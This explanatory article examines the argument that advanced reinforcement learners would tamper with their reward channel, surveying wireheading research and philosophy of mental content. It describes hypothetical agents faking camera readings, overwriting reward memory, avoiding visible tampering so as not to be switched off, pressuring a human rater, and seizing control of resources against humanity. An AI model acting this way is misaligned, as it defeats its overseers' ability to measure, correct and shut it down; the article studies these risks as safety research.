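# The argument that advanced reward-seeking agents would intervene in the provision of their reward

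## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns which actions bring more of it. Designers set up the reward so that it rises when the agent does what they want. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a capable enough agent would interfere with the machinery that delivers the reward, and high reward would then no longer mean that the designers had got what they wanted. Other researchers had already described such behaviour, often calling it wireheading. The 2022 paper derives it from a short list of premises about how a good learner handles uncertainty, so a critic can say which premise fails.

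### A magic box and a camera

One thought experiment involves a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1. The displayed number is always right. A camera points at the display, a character-recognition program turns the picture into a number, and an agent on a computer receives that number as its reward. The agent chooses its actions in the world to make the number high. Michael Cohen, the lead author, and Marcus Hutter used this set-up in an article for The Conversation, and Cohen went through it at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

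No such box exists. Cohen assumes one because any real report on the state of the world might be flawed, and a flawed report causes separate problems, which have a large literature. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make deadly diseases less common and which might judge that the best way is to eliminate all life. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* sets out conditions under which virtually any goal defined by its outcomes leads a capable enough agent to disaster. In cases like these the designers measured the wrong thing, and a better measure might help. The magic box's report can't be improved, so any remaining problem arises between the display and the agent.

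Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming" for this reason. The usual example is a boat in a video game that collects points and neglects the race, and people who see it tend to conclude that the designers should have thought harder about the scoring. He worries that any reward, however well chosen, has to reach the agent through some physical system, which is called the reward channel. Here the channel consists of the lens, the recognition program, the wire and the computer's memory. In other setups it might include a person who types in how satisfied they are, or a feed of economic data that arrives over the internet.

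The interviewers asked Cohen whether the designers could skip the channel and simply tell the agent, in words, to make the world better. Cohen asked in reply where that string of text, added to the agent's actions and observations, would enter the procedure that selects the actions. He said he had seen no convincing proposal, but he did not call the problem insoluble.

The agent's past rewards all matched both the number on the box's display and the number the camera saw. Its records therefore fit two hypotheses: the distal hypothesis, that reward equals what the box displays, and the proximal hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so from that point on the agent picks actions for their effect on what the camera sees. The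 surest way to keep a 1 in front of the camera is to control the camera permanently.

### How such an agent learns and chooses

The argument depends on how the agent learns. In reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from the environment. The observation is whatever else the agent perceives, such as an image or a line of text. *Embedded Agency (2019)* presents this cycle through AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner by Marcus Hutter, one of the 2022 article's three authors. The pathologist William Thompson posed a problem of this kind as early as 1933. He asked how a doctor should assign two untested treatments to successive patients so as to cure the most people. In this problem, the treatment is the action and the cure is the reward.

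Thompson's doctor does not know what the treatments do. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which play Go and chess, start with the rules of the game, so they know what each move does to the board and only have to work out which moves are good. Cohen would rather call that optimal control than reinforcement learning, although he concedes that it does not fit neatly because the opponent also moves. Nobody can give an agent the rules of the real world in the same way, so an agent that does economically useful work there has to learn what its actions do and where its reward comes from.

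The agent learns using world-models, which the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes as answers to how actions cause rewards. A world-model takes everything that has happened so far, plus the next action, and returns a probability for each observation and reward that might follow. The agent considers many world-models at once. Before it has any data, it gives each one a weight, called the prior probability, and the weights add up to 1. After each step, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each world-model's weight by the probability that model had given to what then happened, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The new weights are called the posterior.

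In a version of Thompson's problem, a new drug cures either 80 per cent of patients or 20 per cent, and the agent starts with a weight of one half on each possibility. If one patient recovers, the weights move to 0.8 and 0.2. A second recovery moves them to about 0.94 and 0.06. The weights change because the two models give different probabilities of recovery. If both had given the same probability to everything the agent saw, Bayes' rule would have left the ratio of their weights unchanged, however much the agent observed. The two explanations of the magic-box reward likewise give the same probabilities to what the agent sees until it does something unusual, so its observations before then can't favour either one.

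The agent then needs a rule for choosing. In the notation of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the standard Bayesian rule is:

$$
\pi^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\;\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\, \sum_{k=t}^{m} r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right]
$$

- $\pi$ is a policy, a complete plan that names an action for every history the agent might meet. $\pi^{*}$ is the policy the agent adopts, and $\arg\max$ picks out the policy with the highest score.
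- $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of world-models the agent entertains, and $\nu$ is one of them.
- $h_{<t}$ is the history: all actions, observations and rewards before the present step $t$.
- $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ is the posterior weight of the world-model $\nu$, given that history.
- $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $m$ is the last step whose reward counts.
- $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}[\,\cdot\,]$ is the average total reward to expect if the world works as $\nu$ describes and the agent follows $\pi$.

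For each plan, the agent works out the total reward that each world-model predicts and averages those totals using the posterior weights. It then takes the plan with the highest average.

This formula contains rewards and hypotheses about what produces them, but not the designers' intentions. Those intentions can affect the agent's choice only through the numbers the designers send and the agent's hypotheses about those numbers.

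The step $m$ sets the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts reward. An agent with a short horizon is called myopic. Cohen and Hutter instead multiply each reward by a discount factor once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of a reward now, while with a factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) cuts off the sum of rewards at the end of a fixed episode.

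Whether an experiment is worthwhile depends on the horizon. Suppose the new drug is compared with an old one known to cure 60 per cent of patients. With a single patient, the rule picks the old drug, because the new one offers only a 50 per cent chance of a cure on average. It does the same with two or three patients. With four, it is better to try the new drug once and then stay with whichever drug looks better. This plan yields 2.42 expected cures, against 2.40 from the old drug alone, and the margin widens by 0.04 with every further patient. The formula has no separate term for curiosity and favours the trial only because it raises the expected number of cures.

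No real program could carry out this calculation over a realistic set of world-models. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter admit that this is true of their own agent, which would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. They defend such idealisations by arguing that "future AI" is too vague to prove anything about, whereas a precise algorithm can be analysed even if it is impossible to run. That seems a fair defence of the method, but it leaves open how much of the ideal agent's behaviour carries over to systems that people can build.

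### The six premises

Cohen sets out six assumptions in the interview. As plain sentences they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, meaning the gain it can expect from learning something before it acts.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming prior for the distal hypothesis.
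4. Testing between the distal and the proximal hypothesis costs it little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some plan for gaining lasting control of the reward channel exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents at a game that can be won.

Premises 1 and 3 together imply that the agent will take both hypotheses seriously. People can work out that the reward might come from the camera image, so under premise 1, an agent at least as good at forming hypotheses will work it out too. Under premise 3, the agent won't dismiss this proximal hypothesis before it has any evidence. Without premise 3, the agent could think of the hypothesis but give it so little weight that a sensible planner would ignore it.

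The test with the piece of paper depends on Premises 2 and 4. An agent that understands the value of information will look for an experiment if the result would change its plans and the experiment would give up little reward compared with the amount at stake. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that gives up little reward. He also says that Premise 2 isn't true of every possible agent, since he has designed one that violates it. But he had to do so on purpose, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

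Once the reward has matched the number on the paper, the agent's records contradict the distal hypothesis, and its choice rule favours plans that keep a high number in front of the camera. Under premise 5, one of the agent's possible plans achieves this permanently. People would presumably try to stop the agent. Cohen spends the fewest words on premise 6, which covers that contest, because it "seems pretty clear" to him that a much better player wins a winnable game.

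### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The argument has two conclusions, and a reader can accept one without the other. The more modest conclusion is that the agent intervenes in the provision of its reward. In the University of Oxford's example, an agent receives reward when its camera detects a smiling person, and it glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera. The agent is then useless for its purpose, but it has not yet hurt anyone.

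The strong conclusion is that people do not survive. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter reason that an agent can always spend more energy on protecting its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. It would therefore compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, there would be none left for growing food. They add two further conditions, Premises 5 and 6, which are that an agent can gain this much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest.

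The two conclusions are harder to separate than they look. Strictly, Premises 1 to 4 imply only that the agent would run the experiment and draw the lesson from it. Whether it goes on tampering depends on how people would respond. Cohen says in the interview that an agent that visibly hacked its reward without having taken control of its surroundings would run a real risk of being switched off, so visible, small-scale tampering would be a poor plan for an agent with a long horizon. On his account, then, the modest conclusion does not imply that harmless, visible incidents would warn people of worse to come.

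Both conclusions are conditional. Cohen and colleagues' abstract uses the words "Given a few assumptions" to introduce the argument that the agent will intervene in whatever protocol supplies data about its goal. The abstract does not mention human extinction, but their article in The Conversation does, and it refers to "a handful of plausible assumptions". Cohen told his interviewers that the argument puts uncertainty about the future into its premises. In his account, one may doubt, for instance, that anybody will ever build a reinforcement learner with a long horizon, but if the premises hold, the conclusions hold in practice as well as in theory.

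Cohen believes that the premises are likely to hold and has called the outcome likely in practice, but these judgements are not part of the derivation. The derivation also does not specify when an agent counts as "sufficiently advanced". Cohen thought it plausible, though not particularly likely, that such agents were another eighty years away. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extended the claim from reinforcement learners to long-term planning agents in general, and proposed that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable ones.

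## Earlier work on agents that tamper with their reward

The term wireheading comes from neuroscience, where it means stimulating the brain's reward centre directly, as Olds and Milner did in 1954 when they applied electric current to the brains of rats. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2013) applied the term to machines that interfere with their own reward or utility function, and concluded that nobody had solved the problem for rational, self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

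### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalize the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They place a device called the delusion box between AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, and its environment. Each action then consists of an ordinary move in the environment and a small program that the box runs on whatever the environment sends back. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program and so decide what it will observe. Holding a piece of paper in front of the camera in Cohen's thought experiment is a crude version of this.

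Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would use the box. A reinforcement learner would, and they give a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth at least $p$ to the agent. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, when

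$$
p \;>\; p\,\bar r + (1-p), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \;>\; \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.
$$

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. These figures favour honesty, because the bound is calculated by assuming that in a world without a box the agent would earn perfect reward by honest work and nothing by trying to cheat. A real agent of this type would probably switch to cheating at a lower threshold.

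The goal-seeking agent in their comparison has a fixed goal, defined by what it observes, and halves the value of success for each step of delay. Suppose that real success takes ten steps, while the box can fake the right observations in three. The agent then uses the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{-7}$, which is less than one per cent. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict.

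Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box mostly alone. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version of the agent and expect the learning version to behave similarly. With about the right level of confidence, they call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs.

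Of the three agents that cheat, the reinforcement learner has an advantage because it needs to overwrite only its reward and can still receive the rest of its observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner to a drug user who can still reason and take in information.

That matters in the second half of their paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code either stays the same or becomes a "simpleton" that makes the box output zeros. An agent with the box set to 1 can then lose reward only by losing its original code, so the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. This comes close to the 2022 article's strong conclusion, although the model contains no people who could conflict with the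 agent.

### Maximizing reward or a learned utility

In *Learning what to value*, presented at the same conference, Dewey (2011) proposed changing what the agent maximizes. Dewey points out that a reinforcement learner ranks possible futures only by the rewards they contain. It may learn that serving people brings reward, but it has no reason to keep serving them once it finds an easier source of reward, and it may manipulate whoever provides the reward.

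Dewey's alternative is an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function, meaning the rule that scores how good each possible history is. The agent holds a pool of candidate utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on what has happened. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, it judges each possible future by the probabilities that would hold if that future came about. In symbols close to those of the reward formula:

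$$
a^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{a}\; \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<t}, a)\; \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)
$$

Here $a$ is the next action, $h$ is a complete history that might follow from it, and $U$ is a candidate utility function. $P(h \mid h_{<t}, a)$ is the probability of that history, given the past and the action, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right function, given that history. For a reward maximizer, the total of the rewards in $h$ replaces the whole inner sum.

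The magic box illustrates the difference. Suppose that honest work would bring both the world and the camera reading to 0.7, while covering the camera with paper would raise the reading to 1 and leave the world at 0.2. A reward maximizer that knows these outcomes covers the camera. Suppose instead that the agent is a value learner with two candidate functions, one that scores the world and one that scores the camera reading. If it gives the world function a probability of 0.95 whichever action it takes, honest work has an expected score of 0.7 and covering the camera has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, so it leaves the camera alone. If that probability is below 0.375, it covers the camera.

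So the protection comes from $P(U \mid h)$, the rule for what counts as evidence about values, which the designers have to supply. Dewey notes that any agent can be described as maximizing some utility function over its history, so the form of the agent guarantees nothing until that rule is specified. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a related remedy, which defines utility on the agent's model of the environment and depends on that model being accurate.

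### True and observed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats wireheading as one case of a wider problem that also includes sensor faults and badly chosen scoring rules. It traces the idea to sources including a 2005 book on AIXI by Hutter, a co-author of the paper. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

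Their model gives each state $s$ of the world a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which the designers care about, and an observed reward $\hat R(s)$, which the agent receives. A corruption function $C_s$ turns one into the other:

$$
\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)
$$

$C_s$ changes nothing in a state with a working sensor, but in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. The agent knows neither $\dot R$ nor $C$. Everitt and colleagues measure it by its regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who already knows how the environment works.

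They prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the true reward and the corruption could be any functions at all, then for every policy $\pi$,

$$
\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,s_0,t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, \max_{\check\pi}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,s_0,t),
$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}$ is the regret in the worst environment of the class $\mathcal M$ after $t$ steps from the starting state $s_0$, and $\check\pi$ ranges over all policies. However cleverly the agent learns, its worst case is at least half as bad as that of the worst possible policy.

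A world with two states, a kitchen and a shower, shows why. The robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Both readings may be right, or both may be inverted, so that the kitchen is truly worth 1 and the shower 0. The robot observes the same rewards in either case, whatever it does. A robot that spends a fraction $x$ of its time in the shower loses an average of $1-x$ per step if the readings are right and $x$ if they are inverted, so its worst-case loss is at least one half. If it always chooses the same room, its worst-case loss is 1. The general proof pairs every environment with an inverted counterpart in the same way.

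Some restriction on the corruption is therefore necessary. Suppose the robot knows that at most one room has a false reading. This rules out the fully inverted world, so the true rewards of the kitchen and shower must be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. The robot still can't tell whether the shower's true reward is 0 or 1, but it never loses by standing there, because the kitchen isn't better in any of these cases.

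That comfort disappears once two states may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues then compare two Bayesian agents in a deliberately easy setting, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and most states have a decent true reward. Their RL agent maximizes observed reward. Their CR agent ("corrupt reward") maximizes expected *true* reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. One might expect the CR agent to do much better. Yet there are environments of this easy kind in which the long-run regret of both agents, per step, is

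$$
1 - \frac{1}{n},
$$

where $n$ is the number of states that nobody has certified as safe from corruption. With ten such states that is 0.9 out of a possible 1, and with a hundred it is 0.99. The CR agent fails because, after it has visited every state, its prior makes one of them look best, and some other environment would have produced exactly the same observations while making that state the worst. Everitt and colleagues conclude that treating reward as evidence is "no magic bullet". They also show that an agent can escape the trap under certain conditions if it can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another.

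Their experiments use far simpler learners. In a small grid, one tile displays a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0, while a good tile has a true reward of 0.9 and ordinary tiles have 0.1. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each move by trial and error, 100 times for a million steps each. It ended with an average observed reward of 0.923 and an average true reward of 0.0085. Q-learning has no hypotheses about where reward comes from. It finds the false tile by chance and stays because the observed reward is higher there. This result doesn't depend on any of the 2022 article's premises about advanced reasoning, but it does require a faulty state that the learner can stumble on.

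### What the 2022 argument changes

In Hear This Idea, Cohen says that the distal and proximal hypotheses fit past rewards equally well, and that "past AI risk arguments have missed this point". In a forum comment, he warns that he uses "reward" in an unusual way. His agent does not start out certain that its past rewards *are* the physical signals, and it considers which of the two explanations is correct.

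The claim holds up fairly well against earlier arguments about AI risk. According to the online entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The entry attributes this behaviour to the agent's utility function, which depends only on its inputs. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reinforcement learners aside in a footnote because they may wirehead and, since they do not model themselves, may be unable to protect or improve their own hardware. In these accounts the reward signal is the agent's goal by definition, so the agent has nothing to learn about what its reward tracks.

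Ring and Orseau's argument about a reinforcement learner resembles the 2022 argument. Their agent does not know at first that the delusion box exists. The probability $p$ that it does plays a similar role to the weight on the proximal hypothesis, because an agent that believes in the box believes it can raise its reward by altering its inputs. But Ring and Orseau assume, in a footnote, that the agent has already explored enough to make $p$ as high as their argument needs. The 2022 argument replaces this assumption with premises about the agent's prior and what it would lose by testing.

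Cohen's remark is too strong as a claim about the technical literature in general. Five years earlier, Everitt and colleagues, including one of Cohen's co-authors, published the no-free-lunch proof, whose core idea is that two incompatible accounts of reward can fit the same data. Their CR agent already treats reward as evidence.

The two models differ in what the agent can conclude from holding up the piece of paper. Everitt and colleagues' CR agent treats true reward as a separate quantity that it never observes directly. If the number it receives follows the paper, it may conclude that the paper has corrupted the reading and still believe that the number on the magic box is the true reward. It may stay uncertain forever and guess badly. Cohen's agent tries to learn what determines the number it receives, so the same test refutes the distal hypothesis, and the agent confidently concludes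 that its reward is the signal itself.

The novelty therefore depends on treating a reward that arrives through a tampered channel as evidence about the goal. A designer could exclude such rewards as evidence, but would then need another way to tell the agent which readings to distrust, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that the agent can't work this out from the readings alone.

Dewey's proposal faces a similar question. Cohen and colleagues find that an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", meaning the report from the thing reported. If people send a large reward because they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked sending the reward, and no observation can refute that. A value learner that gets its evidence about utility functions through a camera or a keyboard also receives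 only messages. Whether it avoids tampering depends on how its rule $P(U \mid h)$ treats messages that the agent itself has caused.

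## Two hypotheses about where reward comes from

Both explanations of the magic-box reward are rules for predicting the next reward. Let $b_k$ be the number on the box's display at step $k$, $c_k$ the number in the camera's picture, and $r_k$ the reward. Then:

$$
\text{distal hypothesis: } r_k = b_k \qquad\qquad \text{proximal hypothesis: } r_k = c_k
$$

A complete world-model also has to predict $b_k$ and $c_k$ from the agent's actions. The two hypotheses can make these predictions in the same way, with the same account of how lenses work and which actions improve the world, and differ only in which number becomes the reward.

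### Why past rewards cannot separate them

Suppose the agent has acted for four steps and nothing has come between the box and the camera. The last two columns give the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the reward the agent received.

| Step | Box displays | Camera sees | Reward | Distal | Proximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
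| 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here as a rule about odds. With $\nu_D$ for the distal hypothesis, $\nu_P$ for the proximal one and $h$ for the history so far:

$$
\frac{w(\nu_D \mid h)}{w(\nu_P \mid h)} \;=\; \frac{w(\nu_D)}{w(\nu_P)} \;\times\; \prod_{k} \frac{\nu_D(r_k)}{\nu_P(r_k)}
$$

The fraction on the left is the odds after the data, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before any data. Each factor in the product is the ratio of the probabilities of one reward under the two hypotheses. In the table every factor is 1/1, so the odds don't change. An agent that began by thinking the distal hypothesis nine times as likely still thinks so after four steps, and would after any number of steps like these. The starting odds come from the agent's inductive bias, and these data can't correct them.

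Better equipment doesn't help, because a faultless camera makes the two middle columns agree every time. If the camera sometimes blurred a digit, and the agent had another way of knowing what the box displayed, the blur would serve as a small accidental experiment, and the result would favour the proximal hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues call the problem "a fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal".

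### The sheet of paper

At step 5 the box still displays 0.47, and the agent holds a sheet of paper reading 0.90 in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.47 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 0.90. The reward is 0.90. Taken strictly, the distal hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of zero, so its weight falls to zero.

A sensible agent would allow for faults. Suppose it starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the distal hypothesis, and thinks that if this hypothesis is true, a glitch has a one in a thousand chance of producing exactly 0.90. One test with that result moves the odds to about 10 to 1 against the hypothesis. A second, if glitches are independent, moves them to about 10,000 to 1 against.

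The agent needs some idea of what number the box displays behind the paper, and the blocked camera can't provide it. The agent could run the test when the number has been steady for a while, or look with a second camera that plays no part in the reward. It also has to write a number that differs from the box's, or the test can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

One could amend the distal hypothesis to say that reward equals the displayed number unless something blocks the view, in which case it equals whatever the camera sees. This version fits the test result, but it predicts the same rewards as the proximal hypothesis with or without the paper, so an agent that maximizes predicted reward would act the same way on either hypothesis.

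### Further links in the channel

The camera's picture is only one possible source of reward. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen mentions another hypothesis, that reward equals the number sent down a wire after the character-recognition program has processed the picture. He says there is "a whole class of these", and later considers the hypothesis that reward is the value in a particular memory cell. A different intervention distinguishes each hypothesis from the next. In the table below, the box displays 0.47 throughout, and the agent inserts 0.90 at a different point each time.

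| What the agent does | Box | Camera's picture | Character reader's output | Signal on the wire | Value in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Holds up the paper | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Alters the character reader | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Feeds its own signal into the wire | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overwrites the memory cell | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

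If the agent's program reads its reward from that memory cell, the reward always equals the number in the last column. Each intervention therefore refutes every hypothesis that places the source of reward before the point of interference. The paper test does not refute the camera hypothesis, but altering the character reader does. Cohen therefore says only that the agent will adopt "something like" the proximal model after the paper test.

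The agent may have no reason to go through the remaining hypotheses in the table one by one. Putting a 1 in front of a working camera also produces a 1 in every later column, so the same plan is mostly best under all of them until something damages the equipment in between.

The same problem can arise without a numerical reward. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a system that is meant to obtain gloves and recognises them through a webcam. If its goal is about images that look like gloves, it can succeed by showing the webcam a picture of a glove on a monitor.

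### Which hypotheses an experiment can refute

The last hypothesis in the table is that reward equals whatever value reaches the agent's program as reward. No reward the agent receives can contradict it, because every reward arrives this way.

Designers could keep a particular test from refuting the distal hypothesis. Suppose a guard watches the camera and, whenever paper covers it, types in the number on the box. If the agent holds up its paper and receives 0.47, that refutes the camera hypothesis but not the distal one. But the 0.47 still came through the memory cell, so the result doesn't refute the last hypothesis either, and the agent's next experiment would be to interfere somewhere beyond the guard. A good enough guard might stop every experiment the agent can perform, in which case the odds would stay at their prior values.

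The abstract's statement that the agent can never tell the message from the referent needs a qualification. The agent can settle the question in favour of the message by refuting the rival hypotheses, but it can't settle it in favour of the referent, because the message hypothesis can't be refuted. Being irrefutable doesn't by itself make that hypothesis more probable, since it gains weight only when others fail a test.

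### What the designers "really" rewarded

One of the interviewers asked where the reward was coming from. Cohen replied that the two hypotheses should be called "equally correct" as long as the agent never interrupts the channel. The question has a definite answer only once somebody interferes. If somebody puts paper in front of the camera, the agent receives the number on the paper as its reward, which shows that the reward comes from the machinery.

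The designers can accept that and still insist that they were rewarding the state of the world, and that 0.90 was a false reading. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that some textbooks equate the reward signal with the reward function, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information about a true reward function, which defines the real goals.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explicitly separates the reward given from the reward observed, much as the corruption function of Everitt and colleagues does. A person judges the state of the world and gives an inner reward $\check r$, but the agent sees only the observed reward $r$, which may have changed on the way. In one example, a chess judge gives 1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses, but an agent that has modified its sensor observes 1 in both cases. With the magic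 box, $\check r$ at step 5 is 0.47 and $r$ is 0.90.

Both ways of speaking fit every number in the tables, so we can't use the experiment to choose between them. The agent also doesn't have to be confused about people's intentions. An agent that satisfies Premise 1 could know that the designers meant the box, but this knowledge affects its plans only where $\check r$ helps to predict $r$. The paper test doesn't support Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that the agent may think people liked sending the reward, because people plainly weren't satisfied by the paper. The argument requires only the weaker conclusion about which number arrives.

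The interviewers also suggested holding up sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen asked in reply how one would tell it. If a button meant "this reward is wrong", its signal would also have to reach the computer, and all the data would fit a new proximal hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly longer than the old proximal one, while the distal hypothesis is unchanged. Cohen thought that enough such changes might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent would never consider it, and said he would like people to investigate. That would work by changing the prior, since both hypotheses would still fit the data.

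### The problem of distal content

Cohen took the words "distal" and "proximal" from the philosophy of mind. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson asks what makes a mental representation about a snake rather than about the snake-shaped impression on the retina. The snake normally causes the representation by way of the impression, so both are reliable causes of it. A theory on which a representation is about whatever reliably causes it therefore doesn't determine which of the two it is about.

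The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an example by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Some ocean bacteria die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat is also downwards, into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can draw them up into water that kills them. The magnets have misinformed the bacteria if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bar magnet corresponds to the sheet of paper, and the bacteria's history fits both descriptions of the magnets' function.

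People's mental representations do seem to have distal content. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object, not a pattern of retinal firings, or they wouldn't walk over and sit on it. Philosophers have offered several explanations for this, and applying them to the reward-seeking agent is instructive.

Dretske's answer was that some creatures can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Garson gives the example of a rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and by sound and can learn to recognise them by smell. No fixed list of sensations covers everything that might trigger the rat's representation, so the snake is the only constant thing it could be about. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, which fixes the list. Garson still thinks Dretske's solution works. It fails for the magic-box agent for a simpler reason, which is that all the agent's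 evidence about reward passes through one place. Designers could report the state of the world through ten cameras and a microphone, but every report would end up as a number in the same memory cell, so one short proximal hypothesis would cover them all.

A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an answer associated with Ruth Millikan, who explains a representation's content by how the creature uses it. A frog's visual signal is about food because only food helped the frog's ancestors when they snapped at something. A reward maximizer scores its plans by the number it receives, so a picture of a 1 benefits it in a way that a retinal image doesn't benefit a frog. The analogy with perception is weakest here, and the difference favours Cohen's conclusion.

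Karen Neander argues that the visual system represents objects rather than patterns of light, because evolution selected it to respond to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round. By the same reasoning, the reward signal is about the box, because the designers installed the camera as a means of reporting the box's number. Critics dispute whether Neander's principle fits the rest of her theory. Even if it does, it settles only what the signal means. An agent could accept that meaning and still choose the plan with the highest predicted $r$.

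Cohen borrows the causal chain and its vocabulary from philosophers who ask what a state represents. He asks which of two hypotheses an agent will come to believe, and the agent must already be able to represent both the box and the picture to consider them. A solution to the philosophers' problem wouldn't automatically solve his.

A set of slides by de Font Reaulx draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with perception. A retinal signal updates a person's judgement of how far away an object is, but that judgement is about the object, not the retina. On this view, a reward signal likewise updates a representation of value, but the representation isn't about the signal. A manufactured reward would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, which a person can discount once they know its source. An agent built this way would ignore the 0.90. However, it would have to start out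 convinced that its target lies beyond the signal, and Cohen's agent has no such conviction. People can recognise an illusion because they already believe they are looking at objects, and they can walk round and check.

### A person who types a number

The distal hypothesis is unusually simple in the magic box example because the box displays the correct number. In a more realistic case, a person uses a keyboard to enter how satisfied they are, from 0 to 1. The distal hypothesis is then that reward equals the person's satisfaction. The proximal hypotheses are that reward equals the number typed, the signal from the keyboard, or the value in memory.

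The agent could tell the two hypotheses apart by entering a 1 itself while the person is unhappy, or by pressuring the person to type 1. It would have to judge the person's mood from their face or words, which is less certain than reading a display. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the person was secretly happy, a single test cuts the odds on the distal hypothesis only to a fifth. The paper test on the box, with its one-in-a-thousand chance of a glitch, cut them to a thousandth. So the agent would need more tests, or better ones, such as typing a 1 while the person is angrily trying to pull it away from the keyboard.

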